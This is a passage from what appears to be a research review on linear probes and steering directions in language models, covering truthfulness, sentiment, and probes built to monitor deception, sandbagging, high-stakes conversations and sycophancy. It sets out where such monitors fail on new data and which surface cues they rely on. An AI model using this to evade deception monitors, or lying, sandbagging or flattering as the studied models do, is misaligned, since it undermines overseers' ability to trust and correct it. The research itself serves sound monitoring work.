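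In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues also found that the effect of ablating a head when the network processed familiar strings was only weakly correlated with the effect on new ones, so an intervention result may not carry over to new inputs. Of the heads that had followed nesting depth on familiar strings, 23% no longer did so reliably out of distribution, although the networks' weights were the same in both tests.

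## Truth and sentiment: the best direction to read and the best to steer

Huang and colleagues used interventions to decide where in a network to read, but researchers must also decide which direction to read there. Early work on truthfulness found that a direction can classify well yet steer badly. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Steering along the weights of trained probes raised a combined score for true and informative answers from 30.5% to 34.8%, while steering along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made larger models treat false statements as true, and the difference of means had the stronger effect in seven of eight comparisons. Later experiments have mostly confirmed that the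 best direction to read isn't the best to steer, and have found that the best steering direction depends on the setting. They have done little to test which direction is better to read on unfamiliar text.

Li and colleagues compared the directions by running each at the strength that suited it best. At those strengths, the difference of means changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than four times as much as the probe weights did, so some of its lead could come from stronger steering.

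### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed that advantage and compared a whole range of directions instead of two. Each has the form

r ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Σ is the within-class covariance, which records how activations vary among examples with the same label. I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much Σ matters. When λ is very large, the formula gives the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the formula puts less weight on directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. This usually separates the classes better, and the result is called a discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension of the activation.

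The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with TruthfulQA answers for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. A direction's reading score was its AUROC on held-out answers or reviews. Its steering score for truthfulness was how much steering with it raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was how much steering raised the odds of words like "great" over words like "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

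To equalize the side effect, they measured how far steering changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences:

K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and p₀ and p₁ are the predictions without and with steering. For each model and concept, all directions were compared at the same small value of K.

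In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Reading with the difference of means worked much worse, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the difference of means. In the table, a steering effect of 1 is as strong as that of the difference of means. The "matched" columns come from a control in which the probe and the steering prompts used the same kind of text.

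| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Steering at λ = τ | Matched | Best intermediate direction | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
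| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The split between the best reading and steering directions was more stable than the location of the best steering direction. For sentiment, an intermediate direction first seemed to steer 27% to 56% better than the difference of means, but with matched texts that gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The older rule that the difference of means steers better than a classifier did not hold for truthfulness in Gemma. With the matched control, the discriminant at λ = τ steered better, mostly because the difference of means had become much weaker. The best steering direction there still lay beyond the best reading direction.

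Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. For each layer they found the range of directions within one standard error of the best for reading, and did the same for steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the steering range lay further toward the difference of means. The two ranges did not overlap at all in 55 cases. This is good evidence that the difference between the reading and steering directions doesn't depend on the choice of layer, but weaker evidence about other concepts, because the 60 cases come from three models and two datasets.

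*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) makes a related claim about trained probes in its subtitle, "Unregularized Probes Favor Intervention-Unfaithful Features". It tests this on a language model with an interchange intervention along a probe's direction for birth year. If the model uses that direction, replacing its value in a run about someone born in the 1920s with the value from a run about someone born in the 1980s should move the predicted decade toward the 1980s.

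### Why the directions differ

Haufe and colleagues gave the standard explanation in a 2014 brain imaging paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A classifier's weights are a filter, which combines measurements to recover a signal. A pattern describes how the signal appears in the measurements. The two can look very different because a good filter also uses measurements that contain no signal but help cancel noise.

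*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, gives a simple example. One measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. Adding them recovers the quantity perfectly, so the filter gives both a weight of 1, although the second measurement is unrelated to the quantity. To get the pattern a from the filter w, one multiplies by the covariance of the measurements:

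a = Σₓw.

The second measurement then gets a value of zero. Sadeghi and Becker show that for an ideal discriminant, this calculation gives a multiple of the difference of means.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, which vary independently and follow bell curves within each class. The first is causal and the second is a mere correlate.

| Coordinate | Gap between class means | Variance within each class |
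|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2 | 4 |
| Correlate | 1 | 0.25 |

The difference of means is (2, 1). To get the discriminant, divide each gap by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4). The discriminant relies mostly on the correlate, because the correlate has a smaller gap but much less spread. For any direction r, with Δ for the gaps and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

AUROC = Φ(r·Δ / √(2rᵀΣr)).

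For the discriminant, the gap in scores is 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5 and the variance is 0.5² × 4 + 4² × 0.25 = 5, so its AUROC is Φ(5/√10) = 0.94. The difference of means has the same gap but a variance of 16.25, so its AUROC is 0.81. The difference of means is better for steering, however. A step of length 1 along it moves the causal coordinate by 0.89, compared with 0.12 along the discriminant.

Now let the data change, with both directions frozen.

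| Situation | Discriminant | Difference of means | Causal coordinate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| The correlate's gap vanishes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The causal coordinate's variance rises to 16 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Which direction forecasts better depends on how the new texts differ. If the correlate stops tracking the label, the direction that steers better also reads better. With these numbers, that happens once the correlate's gap has fallen to about 0.35. If the causal coordinate becomes noisier, perhaps because other things in the new texts affect it, the discriminant's advantage grows.

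These scores measure how well each direction recovers the label, such as whether a statement is true, but the model's behavior follows the causal coordinate. Within either class of the original data, the difference of means correlates with the causal coordinate at 0.99, and the discriminant at 0.45. One direction can therefore be worse than another at separating true statements from false ones but better at predicting which statements the model will treat as true. Most of the experiments on truth and sentiment measure only how well a direction recovers the label.

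The geometry doesn't guarantee that the difference of means steers better. If the low-variance coordinate were the causal one, a unit step along the discriminant would move it by 0.99, compared with 0.45 for the difference of means. In experiments, the tested models mostly resembled the first arrangement. Sadeghi and Becker checked this by assuming that behavior responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means. That assumption correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations. But it underestimated the gains from intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so something outside the difference of means also affects sentiment in those models.

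### Truth directions on new kinds of statements

Sadeghi and Becker tested reading only on held-out items from the datasets they had used to find the directions. Marks and Tegmark tested both reading and steering on new kinds of statements. They found directions using simple claims, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and applied them to other kinds, such as claims about what a Spanish word means. The classifier they trained was logistic regression, the standard kind of linear probe. On new datasets they used the plain difference of means (the pattern, in the terms of the example), and they corrected it for covariance (which gives the filter) only when the test data resembled the training data.

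In the steering test, the prompt gave the model two Spanish vocabulary statements with their correct labels and a third to label. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations at the end of the third statement. In the table, 0 means the shift did not change how the model labeled false statements, and 1 means the model labeled them true as confidently as it labeled true ones.

| Source of the direction | 13B, logistic | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic | 70B, difference of means |
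|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, plus negated versions | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from the city statements had about six times the causal effect of the logistic direction, but the two kinds of direction classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Across all the test sets, the difference of means was about as accurate as the trained probes in the two larger models and less accurate in the 7-billion-parameter one. The direction with the much larger causal effect was therefore not clearly more accurate at classification. However, the statements were deliberately simple, and some probes classified more than 95% of the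 Spanish ones correctly, which left little room for a better direction to improve accuracy.

The direction in the bottom row is a clearer warning. It came from nonfactual text whose last token was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely, so it had nothing to do with truth. In the smaller model, it still steered the Spanish statements almost as well as the city direction did. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in those statements, but they diverge in negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the statement false. On datasets of such statements, probes trained on likely and unlikely text classified truth worse than chance. A researcher who validated this direction by steering on Spanish vocabulary would have had a causally validated measure that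 misclassified negated statements.

In other rows, too, higher accuracy didn't come with a larger steering effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but cut the steering effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from cities and their negations had the largest effect of any direction, but Marks and Tegmark note that it classified other datasets poorly, and they couldn't explain why.

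*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found a similar mismatch between layers. Its intervention reflects each activation along the tested direction, to the same distance on the other side of the average. Of the directions tested, the difference of means affected the output most. Reading along it was most robust in the middle layers, but reflecting activations there had a relatively small effect. The paper suggests that this small effect may be weak evidence about the direction, since the edited activations are unusual and errors may build up through the later layers.

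How accurately a probe classified new statements depended more clearly on its training data than on its intervention results. Probes trained on both statements and their opposites generalized better, which Marks and Tegmark attribute to breaking up accidental correlations. If a feature correlates with truth in the original statements and with falsehood in the negated ones, it does little to help a probe trained on both distinguish true from false.

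### Predicting the model's own answers

Labels for truth and sentiment describe the text, but Sadeghi and Becker also built a probe labeled by the model's behavior. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, collected six answers to each, and marked the questions for which all six answers failed to be correct. The probe used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, to predict which questions were marked, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95. The models were allowed to say "I don't know", and most of the marked cases are such replies, so the probe mainly predicts whether the model will decline to answer.

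Here the probe direction, which was the best to read, also steered fairly well. On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering along it raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 32 percentage points in Llama, 28 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 44, 30 and 18 for the difference of means. This is possibly because a probe trained on behavior is more likely to pick up something that drives the behavior. But cross-validation also chose larger values of λ for this concept than the ones that read truthfulness best, so the probe was already closer to the difference of means. The questions came from one dataset, so the test doesn't show how well either direction would work on other kinds of questions.

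The uncertainty in the model's first answer token, an output signal, was better than the probe at one part of the task, distinguishing inconsistent errors from confidently repeated ones.

### Restricting a probe to directions that affect the output

If trained probes rely on directions that do little to the output, one remedy is to forbid them to use such directions. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tried this after working out what determines the effect of a small push. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to tokens associated with that concept. For a small step v in activation space, the change in this probability is approximately

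σ(Jv) × σ(c) × corr(c, Jv).

J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the scores of every token in the vocabulary. The list c has a 1 for each token associated with the concept and a 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is low when the concept's tokens have almost none of the probability or nearly all of it. The third, alignment, measures whether the step favors the concept's tokens over others.

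Shafran and Geva used differences of means to steer four models toward 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the model express the concept less. The direction that best promoted a concept also varied from passage to passage. In early layers, the best direction from one passage, when applied to another, had less than a tenth of the alignment of that passage's own best direction. In later layers, it had at most 40%. The same steering had different effects in different passages even though each model's weights were unchanged, and this is the weak point of the mediation argument.

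Shafran and Geva built what they call causal probes by finding the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for each concept and layer, then training an ordinary linear classifier that could use only those directions. These probes steered better than unrestricted probes, by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, and often matched the difference of means. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

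That is a small loss of accuracy for much better steering, but the detection test was in-distribution. GPT-4.1-mini wrote all the examples by completing 304 sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is", either in a way that clearly expressed a concept or in an ordinary way. The test set used openings that were absent from training, but the same model completed them from the same instructions. A probe could have picked up traces of the instruction to make a concept obvious, which ordinary text wouldn't contain. These results therefore don't show whether causal probes would lose less accuracy than unrestricted ones on ordinary text, which is what matters for forecasting.

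The restriction may also have limited benefit. A direction has high capacity if moving along it changes the output in any way, so a causal probe can still learn to rely on a feature that affects the output for reasons unrelated to the concept. The 128 dimensions also leave plenty of room for correlates. Shafran and Geva estimate that the models' sensitivity is concentrated in a median of about 23 to 47 directions per context.

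### Moving directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether directions found in one model work in another. They fitted a linear map between each pair of models' activations on neutral text, without using the truthfulness or sentiment examples. To use model A's probe on model B, they mapped B's activation into A's coordinates and applied the probe there. To steer B, they mapped A's difference of means into B's coordinates and added the result.

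Across all twelve cases (six ordered pairs of models, two concepts), the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of B's own probe. For example, if B's probe scores 0.96, keeping 85% of the distance above 0.5 gives 0.89. The transferred difference of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of B's own difference of means. In 11 of the 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

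Sadeghi and Becker call this only a tendency. They had decided beforehand that keeping at least 80% would count as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak, and by those rules nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The cases also share the same three models, so they are not independent. AUROC has a ceiling, which makes losses look small. On a scale without a ceiling, the probe kept more than the steering direction in nine cases instead of 11. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so they may account for some of the lost steering effect.

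It is encouraging for monitoring that a probe chosen only for its accuracy can still work when transferred to a second model. The experiment doesn't show that a causally validated direction would have done worse, because Sadeghi and Becker transferred the difference of means for steering and did not compare how well it and the probe read the second model.

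## Detecting deception, high stakes and sycophancy in new settings

Truth and sentiment are convenient to study because their labels are easy to check, but a developer who monitors a deployed model is more likely to care about deception, or about conversations in which a bad answer could do real harm. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio ran the same methods on deception, high stakes and sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wanted to know whether the difference between the best reading and steering directions was an artifact of comparing results from different models, concepts and metrics.

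### Training pairs and test items

For deception, both examples in a training pair contain the same unfinished reply, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The system prompt (the instructions that open a conversation) calls the assistant honest in one example and deceptive in the other. The probe reads only the seven tokens of the unfinished reply, so it can't infer the label from the wording. AI Liar, a test set with 54 examples, works the same way. In one, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the system prompt shows whether this is true. Roleplaying, with 742 examples, is less like the training data because the replies themselves differ. For example, a student who put off an assignment either admits it to the teacher or falsely claims that a grandmother needed urgent surgery.

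One pair of examples for detecting high stakes consists of a request to help design a park and a request to help assess whether a dam will fail. The test set has 2,984 real conversations between people and an assistant, including a low-stakes request for trivia night questions and a high-stakes question about how to strip a car for parts at the roadside.

In one sycophancy example, a geography professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or says it is in Kyrgyzstan. The test set uses arithmetic claims instead, such as 18 − 12 = 5.

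In all of these tests, the replies come from the datasets, so the detection scores are not yet forecasts of what the model itself would generate.

### Detection on unfamiliar data

The probes also pool information across tokens differently. Some use only the last token, others average over all tokens, and logistic regression with attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. The table shows out-of-distribution AUROC.

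| Probe | AI Liar | Roleplaying | Both deception sets | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, average | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
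| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression scores highest for deception overall, but 93% of the combined examples come from Roleplaying. On AI Liar, the difference of means scores highest at 0.992, but there are so few examples that its 95% interval (0.97 to 1.00) overlaps the one for averaged logistic regression (0.93 to 1.00). The high-stakes result is more certain because the two intervals, 0.76 to 0.79 and 0.72 to 0.75, don't overlap.

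The choice of test set affected scores more than the choice of probe did. Averaged logistic regression scored 1.000 on held-out pairs like those used in training, 0.974 on AI Liar and 0.706 on Roleplaying. The averaged difference of means scored only 0.052 lower on Roleplaying.

Even the methods with better scores would work poorly as alarms. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, averaged logistic regression caught 86% of high-stakes prompts in distribution but 5% in the real conversations.

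### Steering the model's judgment

To compare directions causally, Bajwa and Poesio used the normalized indirect effect, or NIE, which they took from Marks and Tegmark. The model reads two worked examples, then a transcript, then a question such as whether the assistant in the transcript was deceptive. The experimenter records

D = P(YES) − P(NO)

and averages it over transcripts with the behavior (D₁) and without it (D₀). Then the experimenter steers the transcripts without the behavior and averages again (D*). Steering applies only to the tokens of the transcript, so it doesn't touch the worked examples or the question. The effect is

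NIE = (D* − D₀) / (D₁ − D₀).

Suppose D averages −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.2 for deceptive ones, and steering raises the honest average to 0. The NIE is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so steering moved the model's average verdict on honest transcripts three quarters of the way to its average on deceptive ones. An NIE above 1 means steering moved the verdict past the deceptive average.

At strength 1, the push along each direction is as large as the difference between the two class averages. The table gives the NIE at strength 2. Difference of means and plain logistic regression both use averaging here.

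| Test set | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Roleplaying | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy | 0.40 | within 0.07 of 0 | 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, the method that steered better was the weaker detector overall, as the earlier work on truth and sentiment would suggest. The AI Liar test set was unusual because the difference of means classified it almost perfectly, but steering with that direction barely changed the model's verdicts. A researcher who required a causal effect on that test set would have rejected its best detector.

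The NIE is hard to compare between datasets because its denominator varies. On the in-distribution high-stakes set, steering with the difference of means moved the NIE from −4.30 at strength −2 to 1.57 at strength 2, a span of 5.87. D can't vary by more than 2, so the denominator was at most 2/5.87, or 0.34. Because the unsteered model gave fairly similar answers about high-stakes and low-stakes prompts, a moderate shift in those answers produces a large NIE.

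The probes and the steering also used mostly different layers. The probes read layer 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. Steering used layers 11 to 15 for deception and 6 to 10 for the other two, with new directions fitted at each layer. The results therefore compare methods of finding a direction. For high stakes and sycophancy, they don't show how well any vector that passed the steering test would have detected the behavior. Bajwa and Poesio chose both sets of layers by how well the difference of means did there, which they acknowledge gives that method a mild advantage.

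### Judging a transcript and writing a reply

In a second steering test, the model wrote its own replies while the experimenters steered every token. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, then scored the replies from 1 to 10 for the behavior and for coherence.

On the high-stakes conversations, the difference of means at strength 2 had an NIE of 1.34, but the score for treating the situation as serious rose only from 1.67 to 2.38, and coherence fell from 6.21 to 3.92. On Roleplaying, the same method at strength 2 left judged deception unchanged at 6.71, despite an NIE of 0.35. On AI Liar, logistic regression produced the largest rise in judged deception, from 2.12 to 3.54, at a strength where its NIE was negative.

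The disagreement was largest for sycophancy. At strength 1, the difference of means raised judged sycophancy on the arithmetic questions from 1.04 to 9.42, while the NIE was −0.92. In its own replies, the model gave in to false claims, but it became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. Coherence had halved at this strength, so damage to the model may explain part of this result. At strength 2, the replies were gibberish.

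Bajwa and Poesio explain the disagreement by saying that the NIE measures how the model perceives a transcript, while the judge measures the behavior that steering produces. To answer a yes/no question about a finished conversation, a model needs some representation of what the conversation is like. What it writes next also depends on its instructions, its training and the words it has already produced, which may outweigh the effect of steering along a single direction. The scores are also noisy, since each averages only 24 replies, and nobody compared the judge's ratings with human ones.

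Steering affected writing on high-stakes prompts like those used in training, where the difference of means raised the score from 4.08 to 7.54. On the real conversations, that effect on behavior mostly disappeared, while the effect on judgment remained large.

A high NIE shows that steering along a direction changes the model's verdict on transcripts. By the mediation argument, readings along that direction might help to forecast such verdicts, for example when the model monitors other conversations. But a high NIE gives no particular reason to expect those readings to forecast well whether the model will deceive someone. Marks and Tegmark's steering test has the same limit, because their models were labeling statements. A measure meant to forecast what a model writes has to be causally validated with an intervention that changes the model's writing.

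Bajwa and Poesio also steered only examples that lacked the behavior, so they tested whether steering could induce it but not whether removing or reversing the direction would suppress it.

### Why the order reversed for sycophancy

The best sycophancy detector was the last-token difference of means, and the strongest steering direction came from logistic regression with attention pooling. Taken at face value, this reverses the order found for deception and high stakes. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the data and the pooling explain the reversal. The replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final answer, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference, while the last token and attention pooling preserve it. Bajwa and Poesio did not test steering with the last-token difference of means, the best detector.

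Holding pooling fixed removes the reversal. Among the averaged probes, logistic regression detected sycophancy slightly better than the difference of means (0.825 versus 0.802, with overlapping intervals), but the difference of means moved the model's verdicts more.

The detection scores may also overstate how well the probes recognize sycophancy. In 29% of the candid training examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether the probes can tell this honest agreement from the sycophantic kind. A detector that responded only to agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree, and tie with the rest:

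0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855.

If the arithmetic test has a similar mix, that figure is close to the best probe's 0.879 and above the scores of both averaged probes. Steering can't establish what such a probe has learned, and tests that remove the signal would be more informative.

### Selecting a subspace without an intervention

Better transfer doesn't always require causal evidence. In an ICML workshop paper, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained logistic regression on the Roleplaying dataset in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then applied it to three other deception datasets. In two, the model acts as a trader and may hide its use of inside information, either in a report or when asked directly. In the third, Sandbagging, the model is instructed to underperform on certain tasks.

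Yoo and Skapars used only part of each activation in their probes. They first computed principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them, and kept the top 100. They then added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved AUROC on the new dataset, and stopped when AUROC no longer improved. The probe's weights still came entirely from Roleplaying. On average the search chose between 8 and 15 components.

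| What the probe could read | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

A few well-chosen components brought the Roleplaying probe close to the level of probes trained directly on the new datasets, which scored between 0.869 and 0.950. On the remaining dataset, which contains direct questions about insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, leaving little room for improvement.

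The bottom row is an upper bound because the search used labeled examples of the deception it was supposed to detect, which someone monitoring for a new kind of deception wouldn't have. The middle row is the fairer test. GPT-5-mini read the Roleplaying examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast and rated how useful it would be elsewhere. Choosing components by those ratings closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on insider trading reports and 25% on Sandbagging.

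The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the whole activation. One component that helped on both datasets in the table contrasts denial and deflection with detailed answers, which sounds like a general feature of deception. But for the same two datasets, the label-guided search also selected a component that GPT-5-mini had rated 3 out of 10, which contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of projects.

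None of this involved intervening on the model, and Yoo and Skapars list the lack of causal validation among their limitations. For the control with "ablated" in its name, they only trained a probe on the 81 components they had not selected. The improvement shows that researchers can find directions that transfer without knowing whether the model uses them. Ablating the selected components while the model writes its replies would show whether the directions that transfer also matter causally.

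### Probe transfer in larger models

The results so far come from one small model, and Bajwa and Poesio think its size is the most likely reason their probes did worse than earlier ones. Their high-stakes data come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama-3.3-70B. The best probes in that paper, trained only on synthetic prompts, averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets. Bajwa and Poesio report that the paper's attention probe scored about 0.96 on the real conversations where their own scored 0.755. But they also cite average scores for the paper's attention probe of 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916 on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters. The average differs by only about 0.03 between the smallest and largest of these models, so most of the gap probably has another cause, unless scores on those conversations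 are unusually sensitive to model size.

McKenzie and colleagues chose their probes for accuracy alone, so the probes are a good example of correlational measures that transfer well. They still relied partly on surface cues. One classified a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". GPT-4o had labeled both the training and the test data, so some of the transfer may reflect how GPT-4o labels stakes, although human labels agreed with its labels fairly well. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that long contexts and conversations with many turns can also cause problems for probes.

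Using larger models has not made deception probes reliable on new datasets. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three deception datasets in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 when tested on the same dataset they were trained on. When tested on a different dataset, probes in the largest model scored between 0.147, far below chance, and 0.774.

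Kumar checked the labels and found that in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples in one dataset, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. The probe in the largest model scored 0.998 on these cases and 1.000 on the real lies. It had learned to recognize the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, so it couldn't have predicted whether the model would actually lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recounts earlier findings that similar probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

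More varied training data also helped probes handle unfamiliar styles. The largest model's probes fell to chance on replies in styles such as pirate talk or sarcasm. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the probes averaged 0.983 on four other styles.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandoned its original answer to a science or mathematics question after a supposed expert gave a different one. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, including sycophantic lying, so the model did contain a usable signal.

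Ying and colleagues could account for almost all the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) with a measure of similarity between the weights of two probes, w_A and w_B:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B).

Because Σ is the covariance of the test data, this is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It makes sense that a probe transfers well when its scores correlate with those of a probe trained for the new domain. But computing the measure requires that second probe, which needs labels from the new domain, so a developer can't use it to anticipate failures on a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of yet.

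Ying and colleagues also steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama on factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by an average of 0.05, while a direction that worked across domains lowered it by 0.07. Choosing by steering effect would have favored the domain-specific directions, which classify other domains at close to chance. They had built these directions to be narrow by first removing the information that the domains share. The effect was also small, since a change of 0.05 shifts the odds by only about 5%. Still, the example shows how a steering test on one task can select a direction that is too narrow for monitoring.

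*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a forecast of deception. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote replies both when instructed to deceive and in scenarios that only gave it an incentive to. On the incentive prompts, steering with a direction from instructed deception raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, and steering with a direction from spontaneous deception raised it to 45.9. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of fabricated replies honest, compared with 35% for random directions, although the number of scenarios was small.

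Probes transferred better the other way, from spontaneous to instructed deception. Those trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best result from instructed to spontaneous was 0.918. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to learn something more general, and that instructed deception is more explicit in the activations and so gives stronger steering directions.

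The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. A forecast would also be most useful there, because a monitor could still stop the reply. But a probe trained there to detect spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of only 0.604, compared with 0.981 for a probe applied to the reply itself. This is possibly because all of these prompts contained an incentive to deceive, so the activations may have been similar whether or not the model went on to deceive. It may also be that whether the model deceives is determined only as it generates the reply. In either case, a direction can have a strong causal effect on deception at a point where the activations are a poor predictor of it.

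## Signals that predict behavior but fail a causal test

The reverse of Luikham's result also occurs. Some probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, but steering the model along directions like the ones these probes use doesn't make its answers more accurate.

### Predicting errors early in the reasoning

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times on every token. The model solved logic puzzles that gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe predicted whether the model's answer was correct from activations averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin kept only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion by that point. On 412 held-out answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe had an AUROC of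 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the model's own token probabilities.

A probe could achieve this just by recognizing hard puzzles. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles and built a stronger baseline that combined the token probabilities with simple facts about each puzzle, such as its length and how many reasoning steps it required. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

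Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle holds difficulty fixed. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe may have been detecting haste. In most of a larger set of 237 pairs, the model committed to its answer earlier in the wrong response than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these early-commitment pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. A simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe on the 73 pairs, so the text also contained much of this information.

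Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including probe weights, the difference of means between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three small networks trained to produce a steering vector. None consistently changed the success rate. One of the networks learned from rewards for success. On 12 held-out tasks with four answers each, steering with it gave 23 successes out of 48 (0.479), compared with 22 (0.458) for a random direction and 21 (0.438) without steering.

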